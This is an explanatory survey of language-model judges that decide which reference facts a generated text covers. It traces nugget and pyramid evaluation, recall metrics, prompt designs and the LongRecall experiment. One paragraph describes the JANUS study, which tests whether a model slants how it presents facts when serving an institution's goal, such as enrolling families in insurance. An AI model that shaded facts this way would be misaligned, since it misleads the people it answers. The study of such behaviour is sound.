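# Using a language model to match reference facts to generated facts: how it works, how reliable it is and how it fails

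## The task: deciding which reference facts a text contains

A text is complete to the extent that it contains what it should. To measure completeness, an evaluator lists the statements that a good text on the subject would include, then reads the text and decides whether it expresses each one. Completeness matters most where an omission can cause harm. For example, a summary of a patient's record can be accurate in every line and still leave out an allergy. People made these decisions for about two decades, mainly in research on question answering and summarisation, but large language models now make many of them.

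### Facts, matches and recall

A *reference fact* is a statement that a good answer should contain, taken from an answer key or a text that the evaluator trusts. A *generated fact* is a statement extracted from the text under evaluation. A *match* is the judgment that one or more generated facts express or entail a reference fact, which then counts as covered. The evaluator makes a *false match* by recording a match when the generated facts do not express or entail the reference fact, and a *missed match* by failing to record one when they do.

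Entailment is looser here than in logic. NIST's *Textual Entailment Search Pilot* (2009), a set of task guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the usual definition: a text entails a statement if a person reading the text would typically infer that the statement is most likely true. The reader may use background knowledge. For example, a sentence about the second flight of the Airbus A380 entails that the aircraft has made its maiden flight, because a second flight presupposes a first. But if the sentence contributes nothing to the inference, it does not entail the statement, even if the statement is true. The guidelines also reject "This plane can carry 600 people" as support for a claim about the A380's capacity, because the plane in question is a Boeing 747.

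Matching feeds a simple formula. Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei (2025), in *LongRecall*, write F for the set of reference facts, G for the set of generated facts, and C(f, G) for the generated facts that cover a particular reference fact f. *Factual recall* is then

$$R(G) = \frac{\text{number of facts } f \text{ in } F \text{ for which } C(f,G) \text{ is not empty}}{\text{number of facts in } F}$$

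A reference fact counts once, whether one generated fact covers it or three cover it together. Factual precision, by contrast, is the share of generated facts that are correct. An answer of one true sentence has perfect precision but may have almost no recall. Most methods for checking generated text measure precision, as Ardestani and colleagues point out, so they don't check for omissions.

### A worked example

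Suppose we ask a model which musicians shaped twentieth-century jazz. The answer key has four reference facts, and we split the model's answer into four single statements, the generated facts.

| Reference fact | Nearest generated fact | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Duke Ellington's orchestra broadcast on the radio from the Cotton Club. | Listeners across the country heard Ellington and his musicians live over the airwaves from the Cotton Club. | Paraphrase |
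| Louis Armstrong made the Hot Five recordings in Chicago. | Satchmo cut his Hot Five discs in Chicago. | Nickname |
| Bill Evans played piano in Miles Davis's band. | Bill Evans played saxophone in Miles Davis's band in the 1980s. | Namesake |
| John Coltrane recorded *Giant Steps* and *A Love Supreme*. | John Coltrane recorded *A Love Supreme* in 1964. | Half-covered |

A careful reader accepts the Ellington fact, since hearing musicians live over the airwaves is hearing them on the radio. The reader also accepts the Armstrong fact, because the generated sentence contains everything except that Satchmo was Armstrong's nickname, which is background knowledge. The reader rejects the Evans fact, because two musicians with that name worked for Davis, more than twenty years apart, and the answer is about the saxophonist.

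The Coltrane fact is harder to judge. A reader who knows jazz will know that Coltrane also recorded *Giant Steps*, but that information isn't in the answer, so it doesn't count. Under a strict rule the fact is uncovered, and factual recall is 2/4, or 0.5. Giving half credit would raise it to 0.625. Factual precision is perfect because all four generated facts are true.

If the answer had also named *Giant Steps* as another Coltrane recording, the two sentences together would have covered the fact, though neither does alone. This is why the definition uses sets of generated facts. Checking every set is impractical, because four generated facts form 15 possible combinations and twenty form more than a million.

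### Answer keys before language models

The procedure goes back to 2003, when NIST needed a way to grade answers to questions such as "Who is Colin Powell?", which call for several facts, only some of which a response may contain. *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (Voorhees, 2003) describes a pilot with 25 such questions. An assessor first listed "information nuggets", facts for which the assessor could decide, yes or no, whether a response contained them. The assessor then marked some nuggets as vital, meaning that a good definition had to include them, and checked which nuggets each response contained. The list for "Who is Christopher Reeve?" had six nuggets, three of them vital: his acting, his accident and his treatment. The sample response mentioned the acting and the accident, so its recall was 2/3.

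The assessors could not compute precision because it required counting every concept in a response, which they found unworkable. For example, it is unclear how many concepts there are in "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake of 'Rear Window'". Recall alone was not enough, because a system could score perfectly by returning the entire document collection. Voorhees therefore used length as a crude substitute for precision. Each nugget found earned an allowance of 100 characters, and a response that exceeded its total allowance lost points.

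NIST adopted the method for the question-answering track of its Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) the same year. Non-vital nuggets became known as "okay" nuggets, meaning that they were worth having but did not count towards recall. According to Voorhees, in *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track*, a response contained a nugget if the two matched conceptually, whatever their wording. Assessors did not apply this rule with perfect consistency. Thirteen pairs of submissions in 2004 happened to contain identical answers to the nugget-graded questions, and in nine of those pairs at least one question received two different scores. In the least consistent pair, 12 questions did. Average scores differed by only 0.012 at most, but the inconsistency in individual judgements affects any comparison of a language model with human assessors.

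Research on summaries produced a similar scheme. Assessors at the Document Understanding Conference estimated what percentage of a reference passage's meaning a summary expressed, in steps of 20, but people who repeated the task gave the same answer only 82% of the time. In *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*, Nenkova and Passonneau replaced this estimate with the pyramid method. Several people summarise the same documents, and annotators identify the "summary content units", each no longer than a clause, that the summaries share. A unit's weight is the number of summaries in which it appears. For example, all four summaries of news about the Lockerbie bombing included the fact that two Libyans were accused, so that unit has a weight of 4. Three included 1991 as the year of the indictment, so the date has a weight of 3. A new summary's score is the total weight of its units divided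 by the highest total possible for a summary with the same number of units.

Nugget evaluation soon adopted the idea. Under the simple vital/okay split, an answer that contained several okay nuggets and no vital one scored zero. Dang and Lin (2007), in *Different Structures for Evaluating Answers to Complex Questions*, describe a version in which a nugget's weight grows with the number of assessors who call it vital, and recall is the weight of the matched nuggets divided by the total weight. The weights change how much each match adds to the score, but someone still has to decide whether the answer contains the nugget.

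### From shared words to language models

Deciding by hand was slow, and researchers tried early on to automate it. In *Automatically Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*, Lin and Demner-Fushman (2005) proposed a measure called POURPRE, which calculates the fraction of a nugget's words that occur in a single passage of the response. They hypothesized that shared words could substitute for the understanding of meaning that matching had seemed to require.

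Word overlap cannot separate the real matches from the bad ones in the jazz example. Excluding articles, prepositions and conjunctions, each of the four reference facts has seven words. The Ellington and Armstrong facts, which are real matches, each share three of those words with their generated counterparts. The Coltrane and Evans facts, which are bad matches, share five and six. Any threshold low enough to accept the real matches therefore also accepts the bad ones. With a threshold of one half, word overlap marks Coltrane and Evans as covered and rejects Ellington and Armstrong. All four verdicts are wrong, but the resulting factual recall of 0.5 is correct because the errors cancel out.

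Yet POURPRE ranked the competing TREC systems in nearly the same order as the human assessors did, probably because systems of that period mostly answered with extracts from news articles, and the nuggets often used wording from the same articles. Word overlap still works well when there are few ways to word an answer. In *CUS-QA* (2025), a test of local knowledge whose answers are mostly names, string-overlap scores for text questions correlated above 0.85 with human judgments of correctness.

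Language models paraphrase freely, and matching on exact wording fails when they do. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) found that it severely underestimated the models' accuracy, mostly by rejecting correct answers given in a different form. Even a trivial difference can make the match fail, as in an example from *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) where the reference answer is "8 September 2010" and the generated answer is "September 8, 2010". With short factual answers, nearly all the errors are rejections of correct answers, and wrong answers are seldom accepted. Longer outputs also produce false matches. *MemLens* (2026), a benchmark of long-term memory in models that handle images and text, reports inflated scores when a model merely mentions the reference string somewhere in its reasoning. In an example from Ardestani and colleagues,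 the answer to a question about influential film directors mentions Jean-Luc Godard, but only as an inspiration for somebody else.

*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) recounts how this mismatch between wording and meaning pushed evaluators towards using language models as judges. In *The Great Nugget Recall*, Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the 2003 procedure around OpenAI's GPT-4o, which both wrote the nuggets and checked answers for them. The model labelled each nugget as supported, partially supported or not supported. The strict version of the score counted only full support, and under that rule the Coltrane fact is not covered. In *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Dietz (2026) argues that people should decide which facts matter and the model should only look for them. She says that the labour of manual matching had held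 back nugget evaluation for years, and that matching is the part that models do well.

How well language models do this is less settled. A model can recognise "Satchmo" as Armstrong because its training data included a lot about jazz. That data also included the fact that Coltrane recorded *Giant Steps*, and a judge that relies on it will credit an answer with that fact even if the answer never mentioned it. Ardestani and colleagues found that judges given everything in one prompt were prone to errors in aligning facts, so they built LongRecall, which splits matching into stages.

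### Rubric criteria as reference facts

Much of the evidence on language-model judges concerns rubrics, which are explicit lists of criteria for grading an output. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, sort rubrics by granularity. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgment, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, and an atomic rubric reduces each criterion to a minimal yes-or-no proposition. "The answer mentions that Louis Armstrong made the Hot Five recordings in Chicago" is an atomic criterion made by adding "The answer mentions that" to a reference fact. Experiments on how reliably models check such criteria are therefore directly relevant to matching.

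Rubric experiments are only partly relevant to matching facts. Many criteria concern tone or format, which have no counterpart in a list of facts. A rubric checker also usually returns only a yes or no, with no link to a generated fact. A judge that accepted the Armstrong fact because of the sentence about Ellington would get full marks in a rubric experiment, and only a record of the link would expose the mistake. The nugget judge that Dietz describes keeps such a record, storing the supporting evidence beside each grade.

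### Measuring the judge

Researchers assess a judge by comparing its verdicts with those of people or other judges. A judge might, for example, accept the Ellington, Armstrong and Evans facts and reject the Coltrane fact.

Match precision is the share of recorded matches that are real, here 2/3. Match recall is the share of real matches that the judge recorded, here 2/2. F1 is their harmonic mean, twice their product divided by their sum, here 0.8. All three measure how accurately the judge matches facts. Factual recall is the share of reference facts that the answer contains, which this judge would put at 0.75 when the true value is 0.5.

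**Balanced accuracy** is the average of the share of covered facts that the judge accepts and the share of uncovered facts that it rejects. The example gives (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. A judge can't score well on this measure just by always giving the more common verdict. If an answer covers 90 of 100 reference facts, a judge that accepts everything is right 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is only 0.5.

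**Cohen's kappa** corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Two judges who each accept 90 facts out of 100 at random will agree on about 82. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the expected agreement, divided by one minus the expected agreement. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. In the jazz example, the judge and the careful reader agree on three of four facts and chance would give two, so kappa is 0.5. On real data, kappa can be close to the raw agreement. The judge in *MemLens* agreed with a second model on 96.4% of 800 items, with a kappa of 0.93.

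**Fleiss' kappa** extends the idea to three or more judges. It takes the share of judge pairs that agree on each item, averages this over the items, and corrects for chance using how often each label occurs overall.

**Kendall's tau** compares two rankings, such as rankings of the same systems by a human's scores and by a model's. It is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. Five systems make ten pairs, so swapping two neighbours lowers tau from 1 to 0.8. Lin and Demner-Fushman say that values above 0.8 are conventionally considered good and that researchers generally aim for 0.9. One version of POURPRE reached 0.833 against the official TREC 2004 ranking, even though it uses the same kind of word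 counting that gets every verdict in the jazz example wrong.

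## What a matching prompt contains and what it returns

A matching prompt is a template with gaps that a program fills in for each answer. The template describes the input, defines what counts as a match and specifies how the model should reply. Code then converts the reply into a score. These choices determine which mistakes the model can make and which of them an evaluator can notice.

### The AutoNuggetizer prompt

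Pradeep and colleagues give the full text of the prompt that checks answers in AutoNuggetizer, their automated version of the nugget method. The system message tells the model to label each nugget in a list according to whether a passage captures it. The user message repeats this in more detail, then gives the search query, the passage and the nuggets. The passage is the whole answer as raw text, up to 400 words, and each nugget is a phrase of at most 12 words. AutoNuggetizer keeps up to 20 nuggets per query but sends at most 10 in a call, so a full list takes two calls.

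The three labels are "support" for a nugget that the passage captures fully, "partial_support" for one it captures partly and "not_support" for one it doesn't capture at all. The prompt doesn't define "captured" further. It includes no examples, and no rule about names, numbers or background knowledge. The model must return only a list of labels, in the order of the nuggets, with no explanations. For the four jazz facts, a correct reply would be "support, support, not_support, partial_support".

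Such a reply costs very little and is easy for code to read. TREC has kept the design. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the judge still labels nuggets in lists with the same three-way choice, though the model is now GPT-4.1. But the reply doesn't show which sentence each label is based on.

### What the judge reads

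The judge uses the question to work out what a fact is about. If the answer key for the jazz question were only a list of names, "Bill Evans" would match a mention of either musician of that name in any role, and only the question would show that the answer has to present him as an influence on jazz. A prompt can omit the question if every reference fact is a complete statement.

If the prompt includes the question, the judge may credit the answer with information that only the question contains. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of whether models can back up clinical claims with verbatim quotes, gives its judge the question, one claim from the answer and the quote cited for that claim. To prevent this error, the prompt labels the question "CONTEXT, NEVER EVIDENCE", which means that only the quote can support the claim. The judge may use the question to learn which patients the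 claim concerns, and must not mark the claim down for leaving out a condition that the question already states.

The number of reference facts is the denominator of factual recall. Most prompts supply a finished list of these facts. The prompt in *HeurekaBench* (2026), a test of AI systems on open-ended biology questions, instead supplies a whole reference answer and a definition of an atomic fact, so the judge has to identify the facts itself. If the judge finds five facts in one call and seven in the next, the same generated answer can receive different scores even if the judge interprets it the same way both times.

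The prompt can include the text under evaluation whole or split into extracted facts or numbered sentences. Whole text keeps its context, so the judge can work out who "he" is in the second sentence about Coltrane, but it can refer to a part of the text only by quoting it. If the text is split, each piece can have an identifier, and the judge can report a link as a pair of identifiers.

### What counts as a match

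Definitions of a match vary a lot. The prompt in *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (2026) has a judge decide which reference facts appear in the memories an AI agent has retrieved. The memories must mention the fact's specific names, places, numbers, dates and key modifiers. Synonyms count, such as "xiao-long-bao" for steamed soup dumplings, but loose paraphrases and partial matches do not. *AuthTrace* (2026), which also tests how well systems gather evidence, is more lenient about form and accepts any passage that carries the key information.

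*DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultation, has a much looser rule. A lawyer's memo covers a case fact if it discusses the related topic, even if the analysis is wrong, and the judge assesses correctness separately. Under this rule, the answer in the jazz example covers all four facts, so its factual recall would be 1.0. It discusses Evans's place in Davis's band, though it would fail the correctness check because it has the wrong Evans. The rule for agent memories would give 0.5 at most, so it makes little sense to compare recall figures from two judges unless their definitions agree.

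With only two labels, the judge has to mark a half-covered fact, like the Coltrane fact, as either covered or uncovered. A third label for partial coverage records such facts separately, so the evaluator can decide later how much credit to give them. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) describes a finer scale, in which a model rates from 0 to 5 how effectively a report addresses a nugget.

Another choice is whether the judge may decline to decide. *Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) detects invented facts by asking a model about its own statements and comparing the new answers with the old. The judge receives facts that code has already paired, and returns 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. It must return a complete list even if it is unsure, so a guess looks the same as a confident verdict. The five examples in the prompt offer little help with hard cases, because none is a near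 miss like the two Bill Evanses. Four are matches, such as "UCLA" and the university's full name, and the only mismatch is "Microsoft" against "Apple".

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) takes the opposite approach in a prompt for grading the work of AI agents against a rubric. If the available evidence can't settle a criterion, the judge withholds credit, sets a flag for missing evidence and writes a note on what is wrong with the criterion. The agent gets the same score as if it had failed the criterion, but the evaluator can find and repair the faulty criterion.

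### Three designs called holistic

Researchers use the word "holistic" for three different designs. To see how much they differ, suppose a question has 13 reference facts and the generated answer yields 15. Thirteen is the average number of answers per question in QAMPARI, a dataset of list questions that Ardestani and colleagues used to test LongRecall.

**Single-prompt matching** is what Ardestani and colleagues mean by a holistic prompt. The judge sees the question, all the reference facts and all the generated facts, and assigns each reference fact to zero or more generated facts. There are 13 × 15 = 195 possible pairs, and doubling both lists would make 780. If several generated facts may jointly cover one reference fact, the judge faces far more possibilities. Fifteen facts form 32,767 combinations, which makes about 426,000 for the 13 reference facts together. Ardestani and colleagues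 found that three generated facts were nearly always enough to cover a reference fact. Limiting the combinations to three facts leaves

$$13 \times \left[\binom{15}{1} + \binom{15}{2} + \binom{15}{3}\right] = 13 \times 575 = 7{,}475.$$

A single reply can't show how many of these the model considered.

**Joint checking against a text** returns 13 verdicts and no links. The judge has to find support for each fact in the text, but it doesn't report where. AutoNuggetizer works this way, although it takes at most 10 nuggets per call and would split the list into calls of 10 and 3. *AuthTrace* uses the word "holistic" for a related design that returns a score from 0 to 3 and a judgment on each claim. It also uses separate checking, with one call for each piece of reference evidence. Here that would take 13 calls, each containing the full text.

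**The whole-answer verdict** is a single label. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) includes a prompt that describes itself as an "independent holistic rubric". The judge gives 1 to a complete and accurate answer and 0 to anything less, so an answer with 12 of the 13 facts scores the same as a refusal. The judge may withhold a score when the evidence leaves a necessary fact unresolved.

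*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses "holistic" for judging a whole response at once, as opposed to checking criteria one at a time. The LongRecall baseline isn't holistic in this sense, because it gives a result for every reference fact.

Results for one design may not apply to another. A judge that agrees with people about whole answers may still be bad at locating 13 separate facts, and accuracy in joint checking doesn't measure whether a judge would link the right facts. Some failures are also visible only in certain designs. Self-mapping, for example, can be seen only in a reply that contains links. A poor result for the "holistic" baseline in LongRecall is therefore weak evidence against AutoNuggetizer, which gives the judge a different task.

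### The JANUS prompt

*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) uses a prompt to link source facts to parts of a model's response. The paper tests whether a model presents the same facts differently when it has an institution's goal to serve, such as enrolling families in an insurance plan. Each scenario has six source facts, three that favour the goal and three that count against it. Code splits the model's response into sentence-like units, including bullet points and short headings. The judge, the small open model Qwen3-8B, then receives the six facts and the units, each with its own identifier, but not the question.

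For every unit, the judge returns the identifiers of the facts that the unit states or clearly paraphrases. A unit may match no fact, one fact or several. For example, one unit about the insurance plan covers both the fixed charge for primary care visits and the rule that urgent care needs no prior authorisation. The prompt also includes rules for cases the judge is likely to find difficult. A general recommendation or conclusion doesn't match a fact unless it repeats something concrete, such as a number or a named limitation. A sentence that names a specific fee or requirement may match even if it omits the exact figure. The judge must copy the identifiers exactly, return a result for every unit and add no explanation.

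Code uses these links to work out which facts the response covers. It can also work out where each fact first appears and how much text the response devotes to it, which are two of the things JANUS measures. Code could not calculate either from AutoNuggetizer's list of labels.

The authors checked the judge by hand on 100 units, which with six facts each made 600 decisions. They agreed with it on 587, or 97.8%, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Most of those agreements were easy, because in 533 of the decisions both sides found no match. The links themselves look less secure:

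| | Judge found a match | Judge found none |
|---|---|---|
| Authors found a match | 54 | 11 |
| Authors found none | 2 | 533 |

Match precision is 54/56, or 0.96, and match recall is 54/65, or 0.83. Some of the missed matches were sentences that left out a number but kept the requirement or charge, which the prompt permits, so the judge doesn't always apply the prompt's rules. A missed match doesn't always lower factual recall, since the judge may match the same fact to another sentence.

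This format can miss a fact that two sentences cover only jointly, as they would if the jazz answer named Coltrane's two albums in separate sentences. A judge that considers each sentence by itself and applies the definition strictly will return an empty list for both, and code can't reconstruct the joint match from two empty lists. The LongRecall baseline instead matches each reference fact to a set of generated facts, so it can record both sentences as joint support. AutoNuggetizer can also accept the fact, because its judge reads the whole passage, but it can't record which sentences supported it.

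### What the reply makes visible

Code can catch some errors in the reply without knowing the right answer, and the output format determines which ones.

| The judge returns | Code can detect | Code cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| One fraction for all facts | An impossible value | Which verdicts are wrong |
| A bare list of labels | A list of the wrong length, an unknown label | Labels that have slipped by one position |
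| A label beside each identifier | A missing, repeated or invented identifier | A label based on the wrong sentence |
| Links between two sets of identifiers | A link to something that doesn't exist or belongs to the wrong list | A link between facts that don't match |
| A quotation for each match | A quotation that isn't in the answer | A real quotation that doesn't support the fact |

The least informative format is a fraction. In the prompt for agent memories, the judge returns the number of covered facts divided by the total, along with a short reason, and the fraction is used as a training reward. With 13 facts, only 14 values are possible, so a reply of exactly 0.5 must be wrong. But a possible value can still be the result of a false match cancelling out a missed one. *HeurekaBench* has its judge label each fact and then choose an overall score from 1 to 5, so an evaluator can at least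 compare the score with the labels.

When the model replies with a list of labels, it can shift them onto the wrong facts. The correct reply for the jazz facts is "support, support, not_support, partial_support". If the model writes the first label twice and then stops at four, the reply becomes "support, support, support, not_support". This reply has the right length and every label is valid, but Evans now has Armstrong's label and Coltrane has Evans's. The error raises factual recall under the strict rule from 0.5 to 0.75.

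Identifiers guard against this. Peng and colleagues wrote the same coverage prompt in two forms, one for checking criteria separately and one for checking them jointly. The joint form tells the judge to repeat each criterion's index beside its verdict and not to rely on position alone. If a verdict is missing, code can identify the criterion it belonged to, and the later verdicts stay matched to their own criteria. The judge can still put the wrong verdict beside the right index.

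The effect of an omission also depends on the format. If the judge lists matches, a fact it overlooks counts as uncovered, which would lower factual recall. If it lists only the absent facts, as in the first step of *DLawBench*, an overlooked fact counts as covered, which would raise recall. Requiring an entry for every fact removes this ambiguity.

Requiring the judge to cite evidence makes a false match easier to catch. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* doesn't let the judge award a criterion unless it cites at least one "verified evidence atom" from the record of the agent's work. The judge can't accept the agent's own account or mere plausibility as a substitute. In fact matching, the equivalent evidence is a quotation from the generated text, which code can search for. A judge that relied on its own knowledge of *Giant Steps* would find nothing in the answer to quote, and a quotation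 that occurs only in the reference list would reveal self-mapping.

However, a quotation can be in the answer without supporting the reference fact, as with the sentence about Bill Evans the saxophonist. The quotation still has to be compared with the fact, which *Verifiable by Construction* has its judge do. Quotations are also less useful for catching missed matches, because a judge that wrongly reports a fact as absent has no sentence to quote.

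A written reason can help explain both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected matches. Peng and colleagues compared the judges' justifications with human ones and could tell which judges had accepted partial evidence and which had added their own requirements. AutoNuggetizer's ban on explanations rules out this analysis. A reason can affect the verdict only if it comes first, because a language model writes from left to right. *Verifiable by Construction* requires its judge to reason before giving a verdict. One of Peng and colleagues' prompts puts the verdict first, though this probably matters less for models that reason before replying, as 17 of their 18 judges did.

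Finally, the evaluator needs a rule for replies that code can't read. Peng and colleagues assign random verdicts to these and keep them in the results. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time, but a tenth of its replies are unreadable. Random verdicts are right half the time, so its measured accuracy would be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86. This four-point drop would come entirely from bad formatting.

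## One prompt against a staged pipeline: the LongRecall experiment

The most direct evidence against single-prompt matching comes from the experiment that introduced LongRecall. Ardestani and colleagues gave the same matching task to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in two ways. The first was a single prompt that contained every fact and left the model to link them. The second was a staged pipeline, in which a program picked out likely matches and asked the model about a few facts at a time. The pipeline scored higher on all three datasets, and by a very large margin on two. Those margins may overstate its advantage, though, because one avoidable error may account for most of the single prompt's false matches.

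### How the pipeline works

LongRecall first splits the generated answer into facts of the same size as the reference facts. If the reference is a list, simple rules use numbers, bullets, colons and parentheses to identify the entries, and each entry becomes one fact. If the reference is prose that annotators have divided into sentences or clauses, the program divides the answer in the same way. For undivided prose, Ardestani and colleagues suggest having a language model break both texts into small statements. A language model prompted with one worked example then replaces pronouns and phrases such as "the director" with names, so that each fact makes sense alone.

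The resulting facts take two forms. A *split-span* fact has a short anchor, usually a name, followed by the evidence for it, as in "Louis Armstrong: made the Hot Five recordings in Chicago". A *monolithic* fact is one statement with no separate anchor.

Each reference fact then goes through up to four steps:

1. A lexical filter looks for generated facts that share words with the reference fact. It divides the number of shared words by the number of different words in the two facts together (the Jaccard similarity), treating near-identical spellings as the same word. Facts above a threshold, which lies between 0.30 and 0.40 depending on the dataset, become candidates. A second measure, based on the characters that both facts contain in the same order, breaks ties and has a threshold of 0.60 to 0.80.
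2. The model checks whether the candidates entail the reference fact. If they do, the fact is covered and the process stops.
3. If they don't, a semantic filter looks for paraphrases. An embedding model turns each fact into a list of numbers, so that facts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program keeps generated facts whose similarity to the reference fact exceeds a threshold between 0.60 and 0.65, and it skips pairs that the model has already rejected.
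4. The model checks the new candidates. If it rejects these as well, the fact is uncovered.

The entailment check uses one of two prompts. For a single strong candidate, the model answers "Match" or "No Match". For several candidates, a multiple-choice prompt has the model pick the best one, or the smallest group that together entails the reference fact. The multiple-choice prompt lets the pipeline credit an answer that names Coltrane's two albums in separate sentences.

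The jazz example shows why there are two filters. If we ignore articles, prepositions and conjunctions, the two Evans facts have a Jaccard similarity of 6/9, or 0.67, and the two Coltrane facts 5/8, or 0.63. The Armstrong facts score 3/11, or 0.27, and the Ellington facts 3/14, or 0.21. So the lexical filter passes the Evans and Coltrane pairs, which are false matches, and misses the Armstrong and Ellington paraphrases. The model should reject the false matches at the first check, and the semantic filter should then find the paraphrases for the second check.

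Running the filter that needs less computation first saves work, because a fact that passes the first check never reaches the second. Processing took 3.5 to 5 seconds per example. But this order works less well for facts that need joint support. Suppose one half of the support shares many words with the reference fact and the other half is a loose paraphrase. The model rejects the first half because it isn't enough alone, and the program blocks that pair, so the second check includes only the other half.

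### The single prompt and its two errors

The rival method was single-prompt matching, as described above, with detailed instructions for the task. Ardestani and colleagues found two typical errors.

The first is *self-mapping*, in which the model links a reference fact to itself instead of to a generated fact. For example, when asked what in the answer covers "Bill Evans played piano in Miles Davis's band", it returns that same sentence from the reference list. The fact then counts as covered even if the answer omits it. Self-mapping occurred mainly with split-span facts, probably because both lists then consist of names followed by evidence and look much alike, and the closest match in the prompt for any reference fact is the fact itself.

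The second error is linking facts that share only a topic or some wording. A statement that Christopher Nolan is a filmmaker doesn't entail that he directed *Inception*, but a model can easily link the two when the prompt contains many facts. This was the main error when the facts were written in expert prose and many of them covered the same subject.

The experiment used three datasets. QAMPARI and RoMQA contain questions with many correct answers. Each answer is a name with a supporting snippet from Wikipedia, so the facts in these two datasets are split-span. ExpertQA contains questions from specialists in 32 fields. Its answers are paragraphs, which the dataset divides into sentence-level claims. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 500 questions each from QAMPARI and RoMQA, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied 200 answers for ExpertQA.

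Four methods then matched the facts: the single prompt, the pipeline with Gemini, the pipeline with the open model Qwen 2.5 32B doing the entailment checks, and string matching. On the list datasets, string matching accepted a fact if its anchor appeared word for word in a generated fact. On ExpertQA, it looked for a long stretch of shared text.

| Who reported a match | QAMPARI | RoMQA | ExpertQA |
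|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt only | 1,210 | 1,461 | 923 |
| Pipeline with Gemini only | 45 | 95 | 844 |
| Pipeline with Qwen only | 4 | 3 | 320 |
| String matching only | 76 | 42 | 35 |
| Two or three methods | 349 | 376 | 597 |
| All four methods | 689 | 312 | 11 |
| No method | 3,314 | 3,126 | 294 |
| Total reference facts | 5,687 | 5,415 | 3,024 |

The single prompt reported a match where the pipeline did not for 21% of the reference facts on QAMPARI, 27% on RoMQA and 31% on ExpertQA. Ardestani and colleagues treat these matches as a sign of self-mapping and topical links, and contrast them with the much smaller percentages for matches that only the pipeline reported.

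The contrast comes partly from how lone matches are counted. The two pipeline variants share their fact extraction and filters, so they tend to make the same matches, and a match that both report isn't a lone match for either. The single prompt has no similar variant to duplicate its matches. On ExpertQA the contrast nearly disappears anyway. The pipeline with Gemini reported 844 matches that no other method made, and the two variants together reported 1,164, more than the single prompt.

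The totals are also hard to interpret. ExpertQA answers have six claims on average, so 200 answers should yield about 1,200 reference facts, but the table has 3,024. The text describes the counts as pairs of a reference fact and a generated fact, which could explain the excess. If so, one reference fact can appear several times when methods link it to different sentences, and some lone matches are disagreements about which sentence covers a fact, not about whether it is covered.

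### What the scores show

Ardestani and colleagues scored the methods on two samples. The standard set has 900 cases, with lone, partly shared and unanimous matches in their natural proportions. The hard set has 300 cases, half of them lone matches and half matches that two or three methods returned. The scores below are F1 scores.

| Method | QAMPARI | RoMQA | ExpertQA | QAMPARI, hard | RoMQA, hard | ExpertQA, hard |
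|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt, Gemini | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Pipeline, Gemini | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Pipeline, Qwen | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| String matching | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.01 |

The first two rows use the same model, so they are the fair comparison. The pipeline leads by 0.34, 0.44 and 0.11 on the standard sets and by 0.37, 0.27 and 0.15 on the hard ones.

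On the list datasets, the single prompt produced too many false matches. For QAMPARI, it found 92% of the real matches in the standard set, but only 36% of the matches it reported were real. For RoMQA, the figures were 85% and 23%. Even an exact search for the name did better overall. The model judged facts well enough to score 0.86 inside a pipeline, so its worse result here suggests that something specific went wrong in the single prompt.

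The published figures also limit how many of the lone matches, which only the single prompt reported, can have been real. On QAMPARI, lone matches make up 51% of all reported matches, or about 459 of the 900 cases. The single prompt's precision and recall imply that the set holds at most about 330 real matches. The pipeline with Gemini found 96% of these, so it missed at most about 13. Only those could be real lone matches, so at least 95% of the lone matches were false. RoMQA gives a similar result.

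The results were different on the expert prose of ExpertQA, where the pipeline was better than the single prompt but still unreliable. With Gemini, the pipeline missed 46% of the real matches, so many of the matches that only the single prompt found could be real. The pipeline's precision was only 0.52, against 0.43 for the single prompt. With Qwen, the pipeline's precision rose to 0.74, but it missed 56% of the real matches.

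The match recall figures may be too high because of how the samples were drawn. The description of both sets mentions only pairs that at least one method matched, although 3,314 of the QAMPARI facts had no match from any method. If the sets leave these facts out, a real match that all four methods missed can't count as an error, and recall is measured only against the real matches that at least one method found. Values such as 0.96 would then overstate the recall of every method, though the ranking of the methods would still hold.

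Ardestani and colleagues report giving each method an equal quota of lone matches in the hard set. With four methods and 150 places, each quota would be about 37, but the pipeline with Qwen had only four lone matches on QAMPARI and three on RoMQA. The quotas can't have been equal on these datasets, so the standard set is the better guide.

### Errors inside the pipeline

Ardestani and colleagues also examined 50 random cases from each dataset's hard set to see which stage had failed. They found no harmful errors in fact extraction. The percentages below are shares of the 50 cases.

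| Error | QAMPARI | RoMQA | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| False match, Gemini | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| False match, Qwen | 6% | 10% | 14% |
| Real match lost in candidate selection, either model | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| Real match rejected at the check, Gemini | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Real match rejected at the check, Qwen | 4% | 6% | 12% |

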